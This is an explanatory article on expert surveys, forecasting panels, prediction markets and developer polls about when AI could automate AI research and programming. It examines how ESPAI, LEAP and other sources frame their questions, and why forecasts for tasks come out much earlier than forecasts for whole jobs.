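# Surveys and crowd forecasts on automating AI research and software engineering

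## What kinds of forecasts are there, and what do they ask?

Forecasts about automating artificial intelligence (AI) research and software engineering are estimates of when AI will be able to do the work of the people who design and program it. AI research here means inventing, training and testing AI models, and software engineering means writing and maintaining computer programs of every kind. Several organisations have collected these estimates from AI researchers, experienced forecasters, users of forecasting websites, programmers and staff of AI companies. The estimates range from a few years to more than a century.

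People are interested in these forecasts partly because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better AI systems, creating a feedback loop. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, points to economic models in which such a loop would compress many years of progress into months. Others are sceptical of effects that large.

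These forecasts are judgments rather than results computed from a formula. To make much use of one, a reader needs to know who made it and which event it was about.

### Who answers, and what they gain from being right

The largest surveys go to published researchers. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote that year to about 20,000 researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in a journal, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those with working addresses. Each participant was due $50, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. The published answers are anonymous, so respondents don't build up individual track records. However, readers can later compare the group's forecast dates with events, at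 least where it is clear that an event has happened. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting.

These surveys are one-off in that each round starts from a new list of authors, so a shift between rounds may mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. A repeated panel questions the same people each time, which lets researchers track how individuals revise their views, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics,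 the AI industry and policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

A "superforecaster" is someone who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s, or who later did very well on the public website Good Judgment Open. Most qualified through the tournament. Both contests were about geopolitics, so superforecasters have a record of good forecasting but don't necessarily know about machine learning.

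A panel can score its members' forecasts of near-term events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for instance, reports accuracy on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. For events decades away, Murphy and colleagues propose identifying the people who do well on short-term questions and looking at their long-term forecasts. This helps only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting, and it will take decades to know whether it does.

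Forecasting platforms don't require an invitation. On Metaculus, the best known for AI questions, any registered user can enter a probability and revise it until the question closes. The site shows a community prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Users earn points and a place on a leaderboard, and tournaments also pay them a share of a cash pool.

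These forecasts depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when an event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, in that two careful readers should agree on which outcomes count. Its administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" if reports of what happened conflict, and annul it if the facts are clear but the rules don't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case. The further ahead the forecast, the harder it is to write rules that will still make sense when the time comes.

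The scoring rule affects whether forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If forecasters scored whatever probability they gave to the actual outcome, an honest forecast of 17% would score 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% would score 0.80, so they would do better by exaggerating. Metaculus therefore bases its scores on the natural logarithm of that probability. The honest forecast then averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54, where higher is better. A rule under which people do best on average by stating what they believe is called a "proper" scoring rule, and LEAP's accuracy prizes are also based on such rules. Under any rule, one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who gave 30% to an event that then happened may have been right to do so. A question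 about when AI research will first be fully automated can produce only one result.

Traders in a prediction market try to profit by buying and selling shares that pay out if an event occurs. If a share that would pay $1 sells for 30 cents, the market's implied probability is about 30%. Markets may use real money or play money. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with an automated dealer that always quoted a price, using a logarithmic scoring rule, were more accurate than markets where traders had to find one another. Like platform questions, markets are settled by written criteria. Traders have only a weak incentive to price shares in events of the 2050s accurately, because buying them ties up money for decades.

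Polls of programmers are the least rigorous of the five sources. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company invites every developer to take part and, in Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), urged them to share the survey. Respondents therefore select themselves, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide. Our World in Data also notes that in 2026 the company reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession.

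The 2025 round had more than 49,000 respondents, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). It included a question on whether AI was a threat to the respondent's current job, with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers. These answers had no date or probability, so no later event could prove any of them wrong. Such a poll is hardly a forecast, but it is a useful record of how people see their prospects.

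### Why a median is not "the date experts expect"

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI can do a certain job by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080. These points outline a probability distribution, which shows how likely the event is to happen in each period. This forecaster gives a 40% chance that it happens between 2030 and 2040, a 40% chance that it happens between 2040 and 2080, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2080 or never.

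The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2040. This forecaster thinks it as likely as not that the event won't have happened by the end of 2040, and gives the year 2040 itself only a few per cent. They could fairly object when news reports call the median "the date experts expect", as they tend to. The later half of the distribution covers far more years than the earlier half, so the average date is roughly a decade after the median, assuming the event is certain to happen eventually. Someone who has to be ready in time may care most about the 10% chance that it happens by 2030.

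To combine a group's answers, the ESPAI team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averages the curves into an aggregate forecast. If one person's median is 2030 and another's is 2090, the median of their combined curve can fall in a year that neither considers a good estimate.

Researchers collect the points in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate how likely the event is within 10, 20 or 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. A perfectly consistent person would produce the same curve in both formats. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one format to see whether real people do.

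Some questions ask for conditional forecasts, and the condition is easily left out when the answers are quoted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that an event would occur before 2100, then the year they expected it if it did occur. If someone answers 60% and gives 2045 as the median year, their forecast implies a 30% chance of the event by 2045, not 50%.

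### Four events under one name

"AI will automate programming" can refer to four different events, and reports often run them together.

Some forecasts are about whether AI will do a particular task, meaning a defined piece of coding or research. ESPAI's list of tasks includes building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model, which means training a text-generating model further for some purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes how LEAP's panelists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Forecasts like these can be checked against a numerical result.

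Some forecasts are about when AI could do a whole job. In ESPAI, an occupation such as "AI researcher" counts as fully automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. The instructions put this as "Think feasibility, not adoption." For single tasks, the ESPAI team used a more exact definition, under which a task is feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A task may therefore be feasible before any existing system performs it, so the lack of such a system does not show that a forecast was wrong.

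The LEAP team settles its nearest equivalent question by a vote. Panelists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel will agree that "artificial general intelligence" exists. The team defines this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas ESPAI requires the machine to be cheaper than the human. The vote makes the question scorable, but the score measures how well people predicted the panel's opinion. The same survey asks when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the team settles that question with METR's measurements.

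Whether companies let AI do the job depends on price, law, trust and habit as well as on what AI can do. Existing questions mostly cover weaker forms of adoption, such as people using AI while they work. LEAP's panelists have forecast the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI, and a play-money market on Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, is based on that question.

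Finally, employment in the job may fall. LEAP's closest question on technology workers is what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have at most a year's experience. This measures employment only indirectly, since the share could drop while the companies' total workforce grew.

AI can do coding tasks without reducing the employment of programmers, because programmers also do other work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who use AI use it mainly for writing code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%), and much less for deploying, running or repairing live systems (20%). A programmer might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing and debugging code, and the other 20 learning what customers need, reviewing colleagues' work and keeping live systems running. If an AI agent took over the writing and debugging,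 the programmer might spend 5 hours instructing it and checking the results, and would still have the other 20 hours of work to do.

Suppose AI takes over some coding tasks, and the software a programmer used to produce in a 40-hour week now takes 25 hours of their time. If their other duties grow in proportion to output, they can produce 60% more software in a full week. If customers want 60% more at the new price, the employer keeps every programmer. If they want twice as much, the employer has to hire, and if demand grows by less than 60%, employment falls. A forecast of what AI can do doesn't measure that demand. Employment can also fall because of a recession unrelated to AI.

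| Source | Date | Who answers | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, run by AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues (2,778 in 2023) | AI could do a stated task; AI could do a whole job, including AI researcher |
| LEAP, described by Murphy and colleagues | Since June 2025 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Test scores; a panel vote on general intelligence; working hours with AI; junior hiring |
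| Pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | August 2025 | 8 experts, 10 superforecasters | AI progress speeds up threefold, given that AI matches top researchers |
| Metaculus | Continuous | Any registered user | Varies; the resolution criteria define it |
| Manifold market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* | Covers 2027 | Traders with play money | People use AI in a given share of working hours |
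| Developer survey by Stack Overflow | 2025 | More than 49,000 developers, self-selected | None; whether AI threatens the respondent's current job |

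## When do AI researchers expect their own job to be automatable?

AI researchers have expected their own job to become automatable later than most other work. In the October 2023 round of ESPAI, their combined forecast reached a 50% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job somewhere between 2053 and 2116. For truck driving, it reached 50% in about 2035. As of October 2025, this was the latest round with published forecasts, because AI Impacts had not released the results of its 2024 round.

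### Who answered which questions

The 2016 round went to 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS), and 738 replied. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach and added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which raised the number of respondents to 2,778.

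Adding venues could have shifted the forecasts even if nobody had changed their mind. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with the rest. The two groups' 50% dates for "AI researcher" were less than six months apart.

To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the organisers gave each person a random selection of questions. Some people got a block of questions about jobs, while others got the question about HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The jobs block ended with a question about FAOL, the point at which machines could do every occupation. That question drew 97 answers in 2016, 202 usable answers in 2022 and 774 in 2023, so the forecasts for "AI researcher" come from far fewer people than took the survey. Respondents also estimated dates for four tasks each from a list that had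 grown to 39 by 2023, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Because the blocks were assigned at random, the people who forecast jobs should resemble those who forecast HLMI, so any difference between their dates probably comes from the questions they were asked.

The jobs block defines a fully automatable job as one that "unaided machines" can do "better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury. Respondents then give forecasts for four "present-day occupations": truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Finally, they name an existing job they think will be among the last to become automatable. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the same wording and the same four jobs as the later questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), so the rounds are comparable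 in this respect.

The questionnaire doesn't specify what an AI researcher does. One respondent may picture a doctoral student running experiments someone else designed, while another may picture the head of a laboratory deciding what to study. AI might be able to replace one many years before the other.

Programmer isn't one of the four jobs, and ESPAI has no forecast for software engineers as an occupation, so it doesn't show when respondents expect AI to replace programmers. Programming appears only in the list of tasks, which includes writing a simple sorting program in Python, building a website that takes payments, and finding and fixing a security flaw in a widely used open-source project.

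### The forecasts for the job

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives dates from the 2016 survey for three of the jobs. For AI researcher, it gives separate dates by the region where respondents took their first degree. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues plot the four jobs on charts without printing the years. Readers can infer limits on these dates from the order of the points and the years that the paper does print.

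| Job | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | 50% date in 2023 | Fall from 2022 to 2023, in years (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | After 2027 | About 2035 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.4) |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | After 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053, but before AI researcher | 5.9 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| AI researcher | 2096 (Europe), 2125 (Asia), 2140 (North America) | Between 2066 and 2164 | Between 2053 and 2116 | 21.8 (8.6 to 35.1) |

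The limits on the date for AI researcher are wide. In the 2023 survey, that date falls after the one for surgeon, which was later than surgeon's 2016 date of 2053, and before the FAOL date of 2116. Grace and colleagues also rank the milestones by how far their dates moved between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher ranks between HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier, and FAOL, which moved 48 years earlier. Adding 13 years to the earlier 2023 limit and 48 to the later one gives the limits for 2022. The last column comes from a separate test on the half of respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

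In the 2016 regional results, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median wait of 109 years for the automation of AI researchers' jobs, but only 104 years for the automation of all jobs. AI research is one of those jobs, so its date can't be later. Few people answered in each region, so a handful of unusual answers could have produced this result. The 44-year gap between the European and North American dates therefore shouldn't be given much weight either.

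A more serious problem is that the answers depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the raw answers for both formats. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for the job of AI researcher to become automatable gave median answers of 25 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. Other respondents, chosen at random from the same pool, were asked how likely this was within 50 years (by 2066), and their median answer was 10%.

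The two groups agreed exactly on truck driving, giving automation a 50% chance within ten years. For surgeons, the median time to a 50% chance was 30 years in one group and 50 in the other. The disagreement was small for jobs that respondents expected AI to master soon and very large for AI research. Respondents seem to have had hardly any idea when AI would do their own work, despite having a fairly definite idea of when it would drive trucks.

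Respondents also disagreed with each other. The official analysis averages everyone's probability for each year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median respondent's probability instead. For AI researcher, as for the other jobs, the median was lower than the average in the early years and higher in the later ones. This happens when a minority gives high probabilities to early dates and another minority gives low probabilities even to distant ones.

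### The fall between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues checked whether forecasts had changed between the two rounds using Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping a share of the highest and lowest answers. An ordinary average would have been useless because some people answered "never", which the analysts entered as 100 million years in the 2023 data. The trimmed average for the job of AI researcher fell by 21.8 years (p = 0.0066), a difference so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if opinion had stayed the same.

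The size of the fall is much less certain. Only about 100 people can have answered the question in this format in 2022, and the confidence interval runs from under 9 years to 35. Grace and colleagues also ran the same test on 39 milestones, so about two should have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value of about 0.0013, and only the fall for HLMI meets that threshold. Still, the forecasts for HLMI, FAOL, surgeon and retail salesperson all moved in the same direction as the forecast for AI researcher, and chance is unlikely to explain all of these shifts together.

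The forecast for AI researchers fell by more years than those for the other three jobs. Part of the reason must be that it started so high, since a forecast of 15 years can't fall by 22. But the forecast for truck drivers hardly moved. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, and both could write text and code, which make up much of an AI researcher's work and almost none of a truck driver's. This suggests that respondents were reacting to evidence about particular jobs rather than becoming more excited about AI in general.

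### Dates for pieces of research

Three of the seven tasks that ESPAI added in 2023 are things AI researchers do. In each of the three, a person gives the AI a short instruction or a published study and no further help.

The easiest of the three tasks is to fine-tune a language model, which means downloading a freely available model and training it further until it scores better on a test chosen in advance. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. The second task is to replicate a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers repeat published studies. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues reported a wait of 12 years, until 2035, for a 50% chance of this. In the hardest task, the AI gets a research question in one sentence, runs a study that helps to answer it, and writes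 a paper that a leading conference could accept. The wait for a 50% chance of this was 19 years, until 2042.

These dates are surprisingly early compared with the forecast for the whole job. Many universities use accepted papers to decide who gets a doctorate, a post or a promotion, so a machine that could turn a one-sentence question into an acceptable paper could do much of what the respondents are paid for. Yet their combined date for the whole job is at least 11 years after 2042, and possibly as many as 74.

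Some of the gap makes sense. In the task, a person has already chosen the question, and choosing well may be the hardest part of research. A researcher also has to notice when a surprising result is a bug, decide when to abandon a project, and train students. The two questions also treat cost differently. A task can count as feasible however much it costs to have AI do it, but a job counts as automatable only if machines can do it more cheaply than people. If a laboratory could have AI write acceptable papers at ten times what it pays a human team, the task would be feasible but the job wouldn't be automatable.

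It is less plausible that these differences explain a gap of several decades. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a tenfold cost disadvantage might not last long. Someone who expects AI to write good papers by 2042 but not to do the job until, say, 2090 has to think that people will still be needed to choose questions and supervise others for almost half a century after AI can run the experiments and write the papers.

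### The question people skipped, and the jobs they thought would last

ESPAI's respondents could skip almost any question, but Grace and colleagues found that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding background questions and write-in answers. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for the "AI researcher" question in the fixed-probabilities format.

There are several possible reasons. AI researcher is the last of the four jobs on the page, and respondents may have tired of filling in boxes. They may also have found this job the hardest to put a number on, which would fit the contradictory answers from 2016. A few may have thought the job would never be automated, although they could have written "never", as some respondents did.

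Unanswered questions affect the result only moderately. If everyone who skipped the question meant "never", the whole group's forecast would reach 50% in the year when those who answered gave about 55%, because they make up nine tenths of the group and 55% of nine tenths is roughly half. Because the curve is so flat, this could move the date back by some years, but it wouldn't turn an early forecast into a late one.

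After answering questions about the four jobs, respondents wrote in an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers using O\*NET, a US government classification of jobs. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science (77); healthcare practitioners (56); management (49); and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

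When the organisers asked which jobs would last longest, the category that came first included AI researchers, mathematicians, statisticians and programmers. Some AI researchers surely named their own job, but the count doesn't separate the occupations. Only a minority chose the category. Its 91 answers would be about 12% of the total if all 774 people who went on to forecast full automation had named a job. The question order may also have raised the count, since respondents had just been thinking about when AI could replace an AI researcher.

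### Do researchers overrate the difficulty of their own work?

AI researchers could easily rank their own job as the last to be automated because it is the only one on the list whose difficulties they know first-hand. They know how many judgement calls go into an experiment, but may see a sales assistant only for the few minutes it takes to buy shoes.

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast dates for automating truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons all moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The 2016 respondents gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automatable by 2027, but the 2023 respondents put that date at about 2035. Judged by the 2023 forecasts, the 2016 respondents underestimated how hard these three jobs would be to automate and overestimated the difficulty of automating their own. The 2023 respondents could be the ones who were wrong, and most of them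 were probably not the same people. But the forecast for AI researchers moved a great deal, when it should have been the steadiest of the four if researchers simply understood their own job best.

The forecast may have changed because researchers had new evidence. Nobody in 2016 had seen a language model write working code, and experts should change their minds when they learn something important about their field. This is a fair defence of the researchers' judgement in 2023, but a weaker defence of their earlier forecasts, because it implies that researchers who knew the job well still didn't know how soon machines could do parts of it. Predicting when AI can do a job takes knowledge of both the job and where AI is heading, and respondents had an advantage over other people in both.

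AI researchers give later dates for automating their own job than for HLMI, but this is weak evidence that they treat AI research as a special case. In 2016 the median wait was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts pointed out that this order makes no sense, because a machine that does every task better than people would also do AI research better. The combined forecasts for 2023 have the same order. But in 2016 the median wait for the automation of all jobs was even longer, at 90 years, so people seem to give later dates whenever a question mentions jobs.

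AI researcher is the only research job among the four on the list, so respondents who think all research is hard to automate give the same answers as those who overestimate how hard their own job is to automate. Adding "physicist" or "historian" to the list would help to tell the two groups apart, as would asking surgeons and truck drivers about the same four jobs.

Forecasts for specific tasks offer a partial substitute, and they show little favouritism by researchers towards their own work. Respondents expected AI to write an acceptable machine-learning paper by 2042, but to produce theorems worthy of top mathematics journals only by 2045 and solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040, two years before it could write a paper in their own field. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because the theorem task requires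 AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, while the machine-learning task supplies the question. Even so, researchers didn't treat their own work as the hardest when the organisers described the tasks exactly. If they overrate its difficulty, they seem to do so when they think about the job as a whole.

Respondents also seem to have given little thought to what would follow if AI could do their job. Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half of them gave it at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. If it is correct, the remaining jobs ought to become automatable soon after AI research does. Yet the median forecast for all jobs was 40 years later than the median for AI researchers. Respondents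 seem more likely to have answered the two questions separately than to have reasoned their way to this gap, although one could defend it by arguing that robots will improve slowly however fast research goes.

More recently, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Calling it urgent suggests that they expect it before the 22nd century, although people can also worry about an unlikely event because its consequences would be serious. The interviewees, some of whom work at the companies building the most advanced models, are also a very different group from the thousands of conference authors whom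 AI Impacts contacts. They broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but their predictions diverged about what happens after that.

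## Why do questions about tasks get earlier dates than questions about jobs?

ESPAI's respondents gave a later date for automating the job of AI researcher than for HLMI, and a still later date for automating all jobs. In the 2023 round, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a combined 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the organisers assigned the questions at random.

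Grace and colleagues report that the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. When AI Impacts introduced the 2023 results, it said the two questions had got very different answers "as always".

### Why the order makes no sense

Both definitions hold machines to the same standard, and both include an instruction to ignore adoption. Since jobs are made of tasks, a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI.

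Full automation of labor (FAOL) could even come before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI covers all tasks, including some that belong to no job, and requires machines that can do the work, whereas FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which first reported the gap between the two forecasts, describes the questions as "logically similar".

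A job takes many tasks, so it must be harder to automate than any one of them, and the difference can be large. Suppose a job has ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of being automatable by a certain year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For the whole job to have a 50% chance, each task would need a chance of about 93%. In practice the tasks aren't independent, because one advance in AI can help with several of them. If they all became automatable together, the chance for the job would be 90%, so the true figure lies somewhere between 35% and 90%.

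This explains why a job should get a later date than one of its tasks, but not the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because HLMI covers every task. If an economy has 100 jobs with ten tasks each, FAOL requires machines to master all 1,000 tasks. HLMI requires the same 1,000, plus any that belong to no job. The chance of HLMI by a given year therefore can't be higher than the chance of FAOL, whatever the probability for each task and however closely the tasks are linked.

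### The answers before any curve fitting

The date 2116 depends partly on the statistical method. Half of the respondents to the FAOL question gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and the furthest year they considered was 2073. Anything later comes from extending the curves that analysts fitted to their answers. Adamczewski also published the raw medians for 2023, which don't depend on fitted curves.

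| What respondents estimated | Median for every task (HLMI) | Median for every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Every row shows later dates for jobs than for tasks. The median respondent to the jobs question put a 10% chance 40 years away, twice as far as the median respondent to the tasks question put a 50% chance. The answer format also affects the dates, but the gap between tasks and jobs appears in both formats.

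Respondents asked about jobs also disagreed more than those asked about tasks. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The answers about tasks never split so sharply. Respondents may have read the jobs question in two different ways, but the same split would appear if they read it the same way and held opposite views.

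### Did respondents take "every" literally?

Taken literally, "every task" includes the hardest thing anyone does at work, but respondents may have pictured typical tasks instead. In the example of ten tasks, someone who thinks of a typical task would answer 90%, when the correct answer may be as low as 35%.

ESPAI's own results suggest that something like this happened. The combined forecast for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics reaches it only in 2050, and the forecasts for automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers reach it later still. If HLMI includes these tasks, it can't arrive before machines can do them. The mathematics problem is a debatable example, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, and very few humans can solve such problems. Surgery is a clearer example, because human workers do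 it every day.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked 289 conference authors when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much weaker condition than "every task", so it should have produced an earlier date. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues analysed the 2016 answers about "every task" by the same method. The comparison is rough, but the weaker condition apparently made no difference.

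This comparison is imperfect because different people answered the two questions, three years apart. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original "every task" question again. This group's date was 2076, 16 years later than the 2019 date for the less strict wording. But the group was small, and its members' forecasts had been slightly later than average in 2016. Even if the wording caused the whole 16-year difference, that would be less than a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

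People take the hardest tasks into account when a question points to them. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about several levels of automation. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. These respondents thought going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. Their date for 99% of tasks was about 2068, while ESPAI's respondents in 2016 and 2022 expected machines to manage 100% by about 2060. The two surveys reached different people, but the comparison fits the idea that respondents who see only the words "every task" think of most tasks.

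If this explanation is right, the later date for jobs may be closer to what researchers would say about "every task" after thinking it through.

### What a job may include besides tasks

Respondents may also have thought that a job contains things no list of tasks captures. A surgeon decides whether to operate, coordinates with the anaesthetist and nurses, and is accountable if the patient dies. The survey's definition counts these as tasks, so HLMI covers them, but a respondent could easily take "task" to mean a well-defined assignment with a clear end. The two forecasts would then be compatible, because machines could become better than people at every such assignment long before they could do a whole job without supervision.

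Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey's designers did. The dates for individual jobs fit this explanation fairly well. Respondents gave dates well before 2047 for truck drivers and retail salespeople, whose duties are comparatively easy to list, and later dates for surgeons and AI researchers. Asking about a job therefore doesn't by itself lead to a late date. But surgery and research are also harder to learn, so the pattern doesn't prove that respondents were thinking about responsibility and judgement.

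Grace and colleagues mention two more possible misreadings in their January 2024 preprint but not in the October 2025 journal version. One is that respondents counted physical work as part of jobs but not tasks. This could explain some of the gap, but other results suggest it isn't the main cause. Respondents expected AI to be able to install a house's electrical wiring by 2040, before HLMI, and they gave AI research one of the latest dates, though it involves hardly any physical work.

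Respondents may also have misread "full automation of labour" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The phrase suggests a world without paid work much more than "high-level machine intelligence" does. We can't tell from the published results how many people read it that way.

### The questions that came first

Respondents who got the FAOL question had just named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. Those who got the HLMI question had no such reminder of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

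Naming a hardest job first could well have pushed the FAOL dates back. Someone who has just written "psychotherapist, 150 years" can't consistently say that machines will be able to do every job in 30. But this can't be the whole explanation, because respondents forecast the job of AI researcher before they named a hardest job, and that date was already later than the one for HLMI. At most, naming a hardest job explains the gap between the AI researcher date and the FAOL date of 2116.

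The date when all occupations are automated depends on the last one to be automated, so it is sensible for respondents to think first about the hardest job. Reminding them of that job therefore doesn't necessarily introduce error.

The gap doesn't seem to come from the opposite problem, in which people who answered about HLMI took the easier items on ESPAI's list of tasks as typical of all tasks. In 2016 the organisers put those items near the end of the survey, after the HLMI question, and the gap was just as wide.

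### The instruction about science

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about jobs were free to allow for a world war, a ban on AI research or an economic collapse, any of which could delay automation.

Respondents would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the gap. On average, they gave a 35% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 12% chance of FAOL. Suppose that the two events are the same and that a disruption would rule out automation within the 20 years. Then the chance of avoiding a disruption would have to be about 12/35, or roughly one in three. Respondents would therefore have to see about a two in three chance of a disaster big enough to halt progress by 2043. If a disruption might only slow progress, they would have to think it even more likely. Some researchers may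 be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't.

The 2019 survey supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe giving the instruction about science only to the people they contacted for a second time. Their new respondents, who apparently didn't get it, still gave almost the same date as the 2016 respondents, who did. The 2019 question also used the weaker definition, which should have made the date earlier, so the two changes may have partly cancelled out. But two effects of several decades each would be unlikely to cancel out almost exactly.

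### An experiment that would settle it

The existing results rule out physical work and the instruction about science as the main causes, and show that the question about the hardest job explains at most part of the gap. They can't separate the other explanations, which all predict an early date for tasks and a late date for jobs. Respondents may be thinking of typical tasks, may believe jobs involve more than tasks, or may be confusing feasibility with adoption. Each person got only one of the two questions, so nobody can check whether one person's answers contradict each other.

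A better experiment would vary each difference between the questions independently. The organisers could randomly give each respondent the task wording or the job wording, with or without the warm-up questions about jobs, and with or without the instruction about science, making eight versions. If as many people took part as answered the two questions in 2023, each version would get about 310 answers, and each comparison would have about 1,240 people on either side.

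Extra versions could test how people understand the words:

- One group would name the hardest task they can think of before forecasting "every task". If their dates moved close to those for jobs, the people who got the ordinary wording had probably been thinking of typical tasks.
- Another group would read that "tasks" include choosing what to do, coordinating with others and taking responsibility for the outcome. A later date here, but not in the first group, would suggest that people normally leave these things out.
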